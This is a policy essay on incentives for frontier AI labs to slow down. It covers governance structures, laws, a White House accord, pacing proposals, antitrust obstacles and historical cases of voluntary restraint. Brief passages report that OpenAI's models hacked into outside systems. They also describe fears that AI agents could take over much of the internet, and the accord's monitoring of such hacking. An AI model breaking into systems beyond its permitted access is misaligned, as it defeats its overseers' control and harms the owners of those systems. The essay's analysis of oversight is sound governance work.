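Anthropic's main safeguard against commercial pressure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. The trustees have only a limited role under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Their main power is to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

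According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust's designers deliberately gave a supermajority of stockholders a check on the trustees, and made the required majority grow over time as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this check might defeat the safeguard, because stockholders could keep trustees from acting against them just by threatening to use it. It also criticized Anthropic for not publishing the percentages that outsiders would need to judge the risk.

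Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, shows how the company now divides control.

| Class of share | Holder | Voting power | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | None |
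| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so an investment fund that wanted faster releases could not win a vote without them, even if every other shareholder agreed. This protects safety-motivated choices from other shareholders, but much less from the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The trustees would gain real control only after enough founders had left, and they still look to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

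Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sell their shares, and if the price falls, Anthropic will find it harder to raise money and to pay staff in shares. It will need a lot of money because, by Mowshowitz's estimate, it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The prospectus presents AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Investors who bought shares on that basis would have the most reason to object if the company slowed that particular work.

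So far, investors have not punished a small delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next large training run by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the laws Amodei proposed the same day, which would also bind competitors.

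Altman has put off OpenAI's listing, but the company is still raising money. In late September, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Investors at that valuation expect growth as much as public shareholders do, so staying private changes the source of the pressure more than its strength.

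### Employees

Frontier labs depend on researchers their competitors would gladly hire. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that rivals offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. If each senior researcher who leaves costs a lab $10 million in recruitment and lost work, then 30 departures in response to four weeks of skipped safety training would cancel the $300 million the lab gained by skipping it.

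The OpenAI staff who brought Altman back showed how strong a threat of this kind can be. Nine in ten employees made the same specific demand, and they had somewhere else to go. But they used their power to defeat a board whose job was to put the mission before profit. Employees can hold a lab to a costly choice only if enough of them care more about that choice than about what they would lose by it, which may include the value of their own shares.

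The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was much milder. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 people at frontier labs signed, including Amodei, chief scientists and company founders. Critics called the letter regulatory capture and virtue signalling, and said it was naive about China. They also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

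That last criticism is fair if the letter was meant to pressure employers. A chief executive who had also signed the letter had nothing to fear from it, and it did not require any lab to change what it was doing. However, it showed each signatory how many colleagues shared the concern, which employees need to know before they can make a joint threat.

Others have acted alone. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge in public attention to AI risk around that time. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken", and the company replied that it was strengthening its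 controls and that it slows down when necessary.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further and urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. A lab that lost all of them at once would find it hard to replace their knowledge or to persuade anyone that it took safety seriously. But if they leave one at a time, the lab can adjust, and its remaining staff will be more comfortable with cutting corners. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* in 1970. The people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and would have complained most effectively if they had stayed.

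Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed there despite putting the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so staying does not mean helping to run a model that is already too dangerous. Employees can also see things that outsiders cannot, such as managers quietly dropping a safeguard.

Employees who report a problem have little influence if managers can safely ignore them. Basu cites a *New York Times* investigation that found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic told investors that losing mission-driven staff was a business risk, but that risk gives employees influence only while they still work there and might leave. They would have the most influence if they agreed in advance which broken promise would make them leave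 together, but the July letter did not specify one.

### Recruits and customers

Amodei's "race to the top" depends on prospective employees and customers. If a safety practice attracts them, a lab that drops it would lose them to someone else. In the running example, if four weeks of safety training also brought in recruits and customers worth $100 million, the gain from skipping it would fall from $300 million to $200 million. Once rivals copied the practice, the lab would lose that advantage, but its rivals would bear the cost too.

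Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because companies respond without anyone coordinating them. The main evidence is Amodei's own experience with recruits who turned down rival companies and told them why. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

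In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) mostly approves of the recruiting method but raises one doubt. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to show that they fit its culture, so they may claim to care about a practice more than they do. When they repeat the claim to other companies, those companies may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway, but a rival that copies a practice for this reason may drop it after learning that recruits care less than it thought.

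Competition for talent encourages some safety practices more than others. A recruit can read a published safety framework, and a competitor can write a similar one in a few months at little cost, which is roughly what happened after 2023. A delayed training run is harder for outsiders to see and much more expensive to copy. The pressure to attract recruits is therefore strongest for low-cost measures, which labs have the least competitive reason to avoid.

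Customers seem to care more about how well a model works. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals'. Customers who leave within a quarter over quality put pressure on a lab to release its next model soon.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic tries to pull other labs towards better safety practices by building some of the most powerful models in the world, which pushes those labs to build theirs faster. If even the industry's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require, he argues, improving them slightly does not make up for reaching superintelligence sooner.

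Amodei accepts half of this, acknowledging "a real tension" because a leading company has more influence on its competitors but its lead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei also says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz concludes from this that Anthropic could keep much of its good influence while racing less hard. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic, but the company's plan to use AI to speed up AI research supports Mowshowitz's description of the second race.

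### What the laws make enforceable

A government can give a lab reason to keep a safeguard by punishing the lab for dropping it, or by requiring the same safeguard of rivals so that keeping it is less of a competitive disadvantage. The laws in force mostly take the first approach, and their penalties vary greatly.

| Rule | What it requires | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish test results with new models; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
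| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | The state's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most capable models; report serious incidents | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| The White House accord | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Nobody | None |

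SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must comply with their own published frameworks, so breaking a promise in one can now be illegal. They may still rewrite the promise, but they must publish the new version and explain their reasons within 30 days of a material change. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which is the kind of change the law allows.

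A fine of $1 million, which a company with OpenAI's revenue takes in about every ten minutes, would not deter a lab that stood to gain $300 million. The disclosure rules probably matter more than the fine. Having to report incidents and publish risk assessments makes it harder for a lab to drop a safeguard quietly, and the whistleblower rules give employees an alternative to staying silent or resigning. New York's similar act takes effect in January 2027.

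Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for going further than both states' laws, with regular risk reports and assessments by independent evaluators. Neither law requires a lab to stop training a model because it is too dangerous.

European law comes closer to that. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its large-scale risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the act.

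A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. In the running example, a one-in-five chance of that fine would cancel the $300 million gain. The law also applies to competitors that sell in Europe, wherever they are based. Its main weakness is that each company proposes its own test of acceptable risk, so regulators would have to show that the company had misapplied the test or chosen an indefensible one. The Commission could not fine these companies until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strict it will be.

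Courts can also make a lab pay for harm it has caused. Amodei wants new regulation to leave this liability intact, so that a careless company could still be sued even if it obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own, partly because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. In the largest disasters, it would pay for only a fraction of the damage.

American labs have asked for stronger rules, but President Trump has chosen a lighter approach. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

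### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it should not enter.
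2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no new legal duties. According to its text, the measures might one day become law, but the companies agreed to adopt them regardless and to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

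A lab that broke the accord would face no fine, and the accord does not specify what level of risk should stop a training run. It could still influence labs, because an auditor's written warning would make it harder for directors sued by shareholders or victims to claim that they had not known about a danger. All the leading American labs also signed, so none of them has to pay for audits that its closest rivals avoid.

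Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". According to Basu, David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. If Sacks's view prevails, the American government will let the labs decide whether to hold back.

### When the government pushes the other way

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can also make restraint harder for a lab. When Anthropic would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

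Anthropic challenged two designations in court. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

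The original disagreement was about permitted use, but the appeals court's reasoning could also apply to training. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and training is the main way a lab influences a model. A lab that trains its models to refuse certain military tasks might therefore worry about losing government business, even if its contracts don't restrict those tasks.

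Anthropic has kept its position despite these losses, so government pressure does not always succeed. But the company was growing very quickly and could afford to lose a customer. The penalty may have more effect on a weaker competitor that is deciding whether to set similar limits.

### An agreement to slow down

A lab's rivals could change its financial calculation more than anyone else. In the running example, the leading lab's cost of waiting falls by $700 million if its rival waits too. An agreement that both labs kept would therefore turn a loss of $300 million into a gain of $400 million, without a fine or a subsidy.

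In September, Amodei (2026) proposed such an arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Here, pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, while training continues. Amodei argued for doing this now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable AI agents could take over much of the internet.

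The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way to check that each side complies.

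In November, Amodei proposed legislation based on the second step. Labs would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.

The most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which models build their own successors without human understanding. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume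 that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay by itself, as an experiment. That is only 16% to 23% of the 60 to 90 days Amodei considers reasonable for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small compared with the danger. It is also consistent with the argument from competition, under which we would expect a lab to accept a much smaller delay when its rivals do not share it.

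### Who watches the watchers

An agreement to slow down needs a way to detect cheating, and the embedded evaluators would provide it. They would check whether a lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. If evaluators raise the chance of catching a broken promise from 50% to 90%, the loss needed to deter a lab from a $300 million gain falls from $600 million to about $333 million, but someone still has to impose that loss.

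Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf replies that banks accept these supervisors only because the law requires them and regulators can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, Karpf expects embedded evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

Pay makes it harder for outside evaluators to stay independent of a lab. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the salary will eventually want to join the company. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, the money probably comes from people with a stake in Anthropic's success. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example, has too few staff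 and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

METR's record gives some support to both sides. METR published a finding about Anthropic's warning threshold that a captured evaluator would have had reason to avoid. But Anthropic's cuts to METR's later report show that even an honest evaluator can depend on the company for access and for permission to publish. A law that guaranteed evaluators access and the right to publish, and funded them through a levy on all the labs, would answer much of Karpf's objection.

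Karpf's broader complaint is that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it was not strong enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The claim that the proposals benefit Anthropic is less convincing for the waiting period, which would restrict the labs with the most capable models, including Anthropic. But the company could revise any of the voluntary measures it has announced, which is a good reason to prefer a law.

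### The antitrust obstacle

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay better products looks like one. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

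Safety is hard to weigh in that comparison. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs that slowed down together because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

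Four people who subscribe to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). They hope to represent other subscribers. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies coordinated a slowdown, which could harm paying customers. The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because rivals that independently make the same decision do not break antitrust law. If they succeed, the law triples their damages.

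Amodei wants an antitrust exemption, and the government has been hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called for deep suspicion of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said such companies want barriers against new competitors. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, describes his remarks as a personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Critics of corporate power also oppose the request, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

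Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Several preferred guidance from the agencies, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. Guidance would be faster than legislation and easier to withdraw, but it would not prevent private lawsuits like the one from the four subscribers.

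Competitors have a safer route, because American law generally allows them to lobby together for legislation. If Congress imposed the waiting period, the labs would not need an agreement with each other. An enforced law would also remove the temptation to cheat that comes with a voluntary deal.

### The capture objection and the outsiders

In September, Sacks challenged the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. The challenge exposes anyone who uses regulation as an excuse to do nothing, and some of the labs' safety measures clearly need no law. But it does not show that a lab is insincere if it wants rivals to slow down too, because in an assurance game a lab that would willingly slow down with others still loses by doing so alone.

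The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because rules often cost a new company more than an established one, but whether it applies depends on the rule. Requiring every AI developer to have a licence would protect the leaders, while a waiting period only for models well beyond the current frontier would mostly restrain them and give followers time to catch up. An antitrust exemption is more suspect, since companies could use private talks about the pace of research to discuss prices or release dates.

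Trailing labs outside an agreement create a different problem, because they catch up whenever its members wait. Amazon, which released the strongest American open-weight model in December, did not sign the White House accord. Congress could bind American companies like Amazon by law, but not developers in China. If the waiting period delayed American labs by the two months Lifland expects, and Chinese labs did not slow down, the American labs could lose about two-thirds of the three-month lead Raschka measured.

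Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety. Lifland thinks this would not gain nearly enough time, because making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first.

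## Voluntary restraint in other fields

Physicists, governments, biologists and companies have all agreed at some time to forgo an advantage. Six cases that began between 1936 and 2015 show how long such agreements last and what ends them. The parties in each case were free to change their minds, whereas the garages, rating agencies and airlines discussed earlier all worked under some government regulation.

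### Fission papers, 1939 and 1940

In 1935, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He was worried about a chain reaction, which might power a bomb. In a chain reaction, a particle splits an atomic nucleus and releases more particles, which split more nuclei. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how leading British physicists dismissed both the chain reaction and the proposed secrecy. Szilard had expected this, and wrote that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

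In January 1939, news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. A chain reaction would be possible if each fission released enough new neutrons. Szilard again called for secrecy, and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down a possibility he considered remote, while Szilard, as he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, thought "the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen".

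By mid-March, physicists at Columbia and a Paris team led by Frédéric Joliot had both detected the neutrons. Fermi, outvoted by Szilard and Edward Teller, asked the *Physical Review* to delay Columbia's papers. Szilard's circle then worked out a plan for physicists to send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who had been first, and for the journals to delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

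Joliot's team refused in early April. They believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and they found it hard to believe that everyone would follow it. If someone else published first, the team might lose the credit and then the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

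Joliot's team also thought the Americans had already broken the silence, because a press release had described a Washington experiment as if it had produced the crucial result. The experiment had actually detected a different and harmless kind of neutron. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, instead blames a letter that the *Physical Review* published because its authors had submitted it before everyone had joined. In both versions, an apparent breach helped discourage a hesitant partner, although nobody had cheated.

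On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. According to Weart, it prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

A second attempt at secrecy succeeded a year later. Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design, and a senior colleague persuaded a furious Fermi to keep quiet about a carbon measurement. It showed that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

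In June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter describing the first step towards making plutonium, and physicists protested from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send him papers on fission. A committee of physicists decided which papers to hold back, and Breit promised the authors that their work would eventually appear with its original dates. Within weeks, the system covered all American fission research. Smyth stresses that the system, still nominally in force in June 1945, was "purely voluntary".

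The risks had changed between the two attempts. In 1939, a laboratory that kept quiet risked losing credit to friendly competitors. By mid-1940, Germany was defeating France, and a physicist who published risked helping a likely enemy. Breit's scheme also protected authors' credit and worked through a handful of journals that handled nearly all the important American papers. But the physicists continued their research and held back only from publishing, so the case is better evidence that competitors can keep a secret than that they can slow their work.

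### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Public fear of radioactive fallout grew, and in March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure this put on President Eisenhower, whose advisers were divided. In August, he offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October if the others did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October.

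The moratorium survived a breach in its first week. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) announced in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet Union had continued testing after the deadline. He said this released the United States from its offer, but that the country would continue its suspension "for the time being". The Soviet tests soon stopped. If the United States had strictly matched Soviet behaviour, the moratorium would have ended almost as soon as it began.

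The agreement became looser as the talks continued. According to *Atom Tests*, a newspaper report from Moscow, the Soviet government promised in August 1959 not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. That December, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States free to test again, though it would give notice first. From then on, the moratorium had no end date and no agreed condition for ending it.

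France, which had not joined the testing moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. In May, the Soviet negotiator threatened to resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again, The Press reported in *Test Ban Talks* (1961). He accused Britain and the United States of benefiting from the French results, which both denied. The Soviet promise not to test unless a Western power did resembled the competitor clauses in AI labs' safety frameworks. It had a similar weakness, because the Soviet Union could decide for itself whose tests counted as Western.

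On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. French testing was probably more of an excuse than a cause. An American negotiator pointed out that France had not tested since the Soviet threat in May. The United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) concluded that the Soviet military wanted new tests, most urgently for missile defences, and that the Berlin crisis had also given Soviet leaders a political reason to test. They had probably made the decision in late July, after many months of preparing test sites.

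The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department had also been pressing to resume testing, arguing that the moratorium delayed weapons development and endangered the country, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, six days after the Soviet announcement. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and some of Kennedy's own advisers doubted that the United States had to respond in kind, but it resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so the moratorium had only postponed much of the testing it held back.

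How easily each side could detect the other's tests affected the negotiations that followed. In 1958, experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, but would miss about a tenth of underground explosions of five kilotons. Telling a small underground test from an earthquake might require an on-site inspection. American negotiators at first wanted about 20 inspections a year and later considered as few as five or six. The Soviet Union never offered more than three. Khrushchev later admitted that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". An AI lab that trails its competitors has a similar reason to keep outside evaluators away.

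A pact that neither side can verify may collapse from suspicion even if both sides keep it. Some Americans suspected that the Soviet Union had been testing secretly throughout the nuclear test moratorium. The Spectator (1961) described this charge as the main excuse for resuming American tests, and noted that nobody in the West could rule it out. After the moratorium collapsed, the CIA (1961) still considered secret Soviet tests possible.

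In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions. They left underground tests legal. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success, but it also made underground testing routine. France and China ignored it and tested in the atmosphere for years.

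### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to combine genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters with genes from bacteria. In June 1971, another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object. The standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might spread cancer genes to people. Berg could not be certain that even the laboratory's own staff were safe, and he postponed the experiment.

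In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up an advisory committee to write guidelines. They acknowledged that the risks were potential rather than proven and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

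According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause, although many scientists protested. In February 1975, seven months into the pause, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict precautions.

The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. They matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and to a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use weakened bacteria of which only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines replaced biologists' earlier promise with enforceable rules, because the NIH paid for most American work in the field and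 a laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding.

Others continued to dispute the research after the agreement. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls five years of angry argument, with bills in Congress and state legislatures and lawsuits to stop the research. The guidelines allowed for revision, and researchers eased them as experience showed that the dangers were small. Greenfieldboyce (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the basic safeguards remain in place.

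Biologists gave up relatively little by holding back. They lost some months in a race for discoveries, but so did their competitors, and all of them could work on other experiments in the meantime. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety and commercial ambition even then. Two of the letter's signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the basic method of gene cloning, and Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause. Much of the commercial opportunity remained when the pause ended, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

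Asilomar has since become the standard example of scientists regulating themselves. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls the meeting "near-mythic" and argues that its legacy is this approach rather than any specific rule. One reason for caution about the example is that the evidence turned out to be reassuring, so the pause was never tested under the hardest conditions. If the evidence had shown a serious danger, biologists would have had to give up valuable experiments for years, and by then biotechnology companies would have had far more to lose.

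### Liquor advertising, 1936 to 1996

American distillers stopped advertising on the radio in 1936 and extended the ban to television in 1948, though no federal law required them to. The Cato Institute describes the radio ban as a concession to people angry about the end of Prohibition. Brewers and winemakers faced less hostility and never adopted a similar ban.

Distillers kept the ban for decades even though their closest competitors did not share it. But Americans had been drinking less liquor per person since 1975, and by the 1990s distillers saw the ban as a handicap. The Canadian company Seagram broke it cautiously. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*, the company first advertised Crown Royal whisky in March 1996, during a little-watched equestrian event on cable. In June, it ran the same ad on a local station in Corpus Christi, Texas, and about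 100 people called with mixed opinions.

The Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996) reported Seagram's complaint that the ban penalised spirits because beer and wine faced no restrictions. AI labs make a similar complaint about competitors who skip the labs' safeguards. The other distillers did not punish Seagram. The breach was public, but that only showed them how little Seagram had suffered for it. In November, the trade association's policy-makers voted unanimously to drop the ban, according to The Spokesman-Review.

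The big television networks held out much longer. CBS, ABC and NBC refused liquor commercials in 1996, and the Los Angeles Times (1998) found that they and Fox were still refusing them two years later, so Seagram had to look for independent stations in smaller markets. In December 2001, NBC agreed to carry advertisements for Smirnoff vodka, but it abandoned the plan within months, after members of Congress objected. Networks had plenty of other advertisers and depended on the government's goodwill, so they lost less by refusing liquor commercials than the distillers had lost from the ban.

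### Face recognition, 2011 to the present

In 2011, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built a system to identify people from photographs but had decided not to release it. He feared people would misuse it. In December 2018, Google said its cloud business would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through technology and policy questions. Google later faced a similar choice over LaMDA, an early chatbot.

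A start-up called Clearview AI built the kind of search tool that Google had held back. In January 2020, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* revealed that Clearview had copied more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites. Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its tool in the past year. It had needed only publicly visible photographs and known techniques, not Google's data or engineers. Google's restraint lasted, but it delayed the product by a few years at most.

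In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft pledged within four days of each other to restrict face recognition. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred police from using its system, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until the country had a national law, grounded in human rights, to govern it.

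In 2021, Amazon indefinitely extended its short pause on police use of its face recognition software. Congress had still not passed a national law on the technology in 2024, when Microsoft barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. Both companies kept their restrictions while Clearview and established suppliers, such as NEC and Idemia, kept selling to the police.

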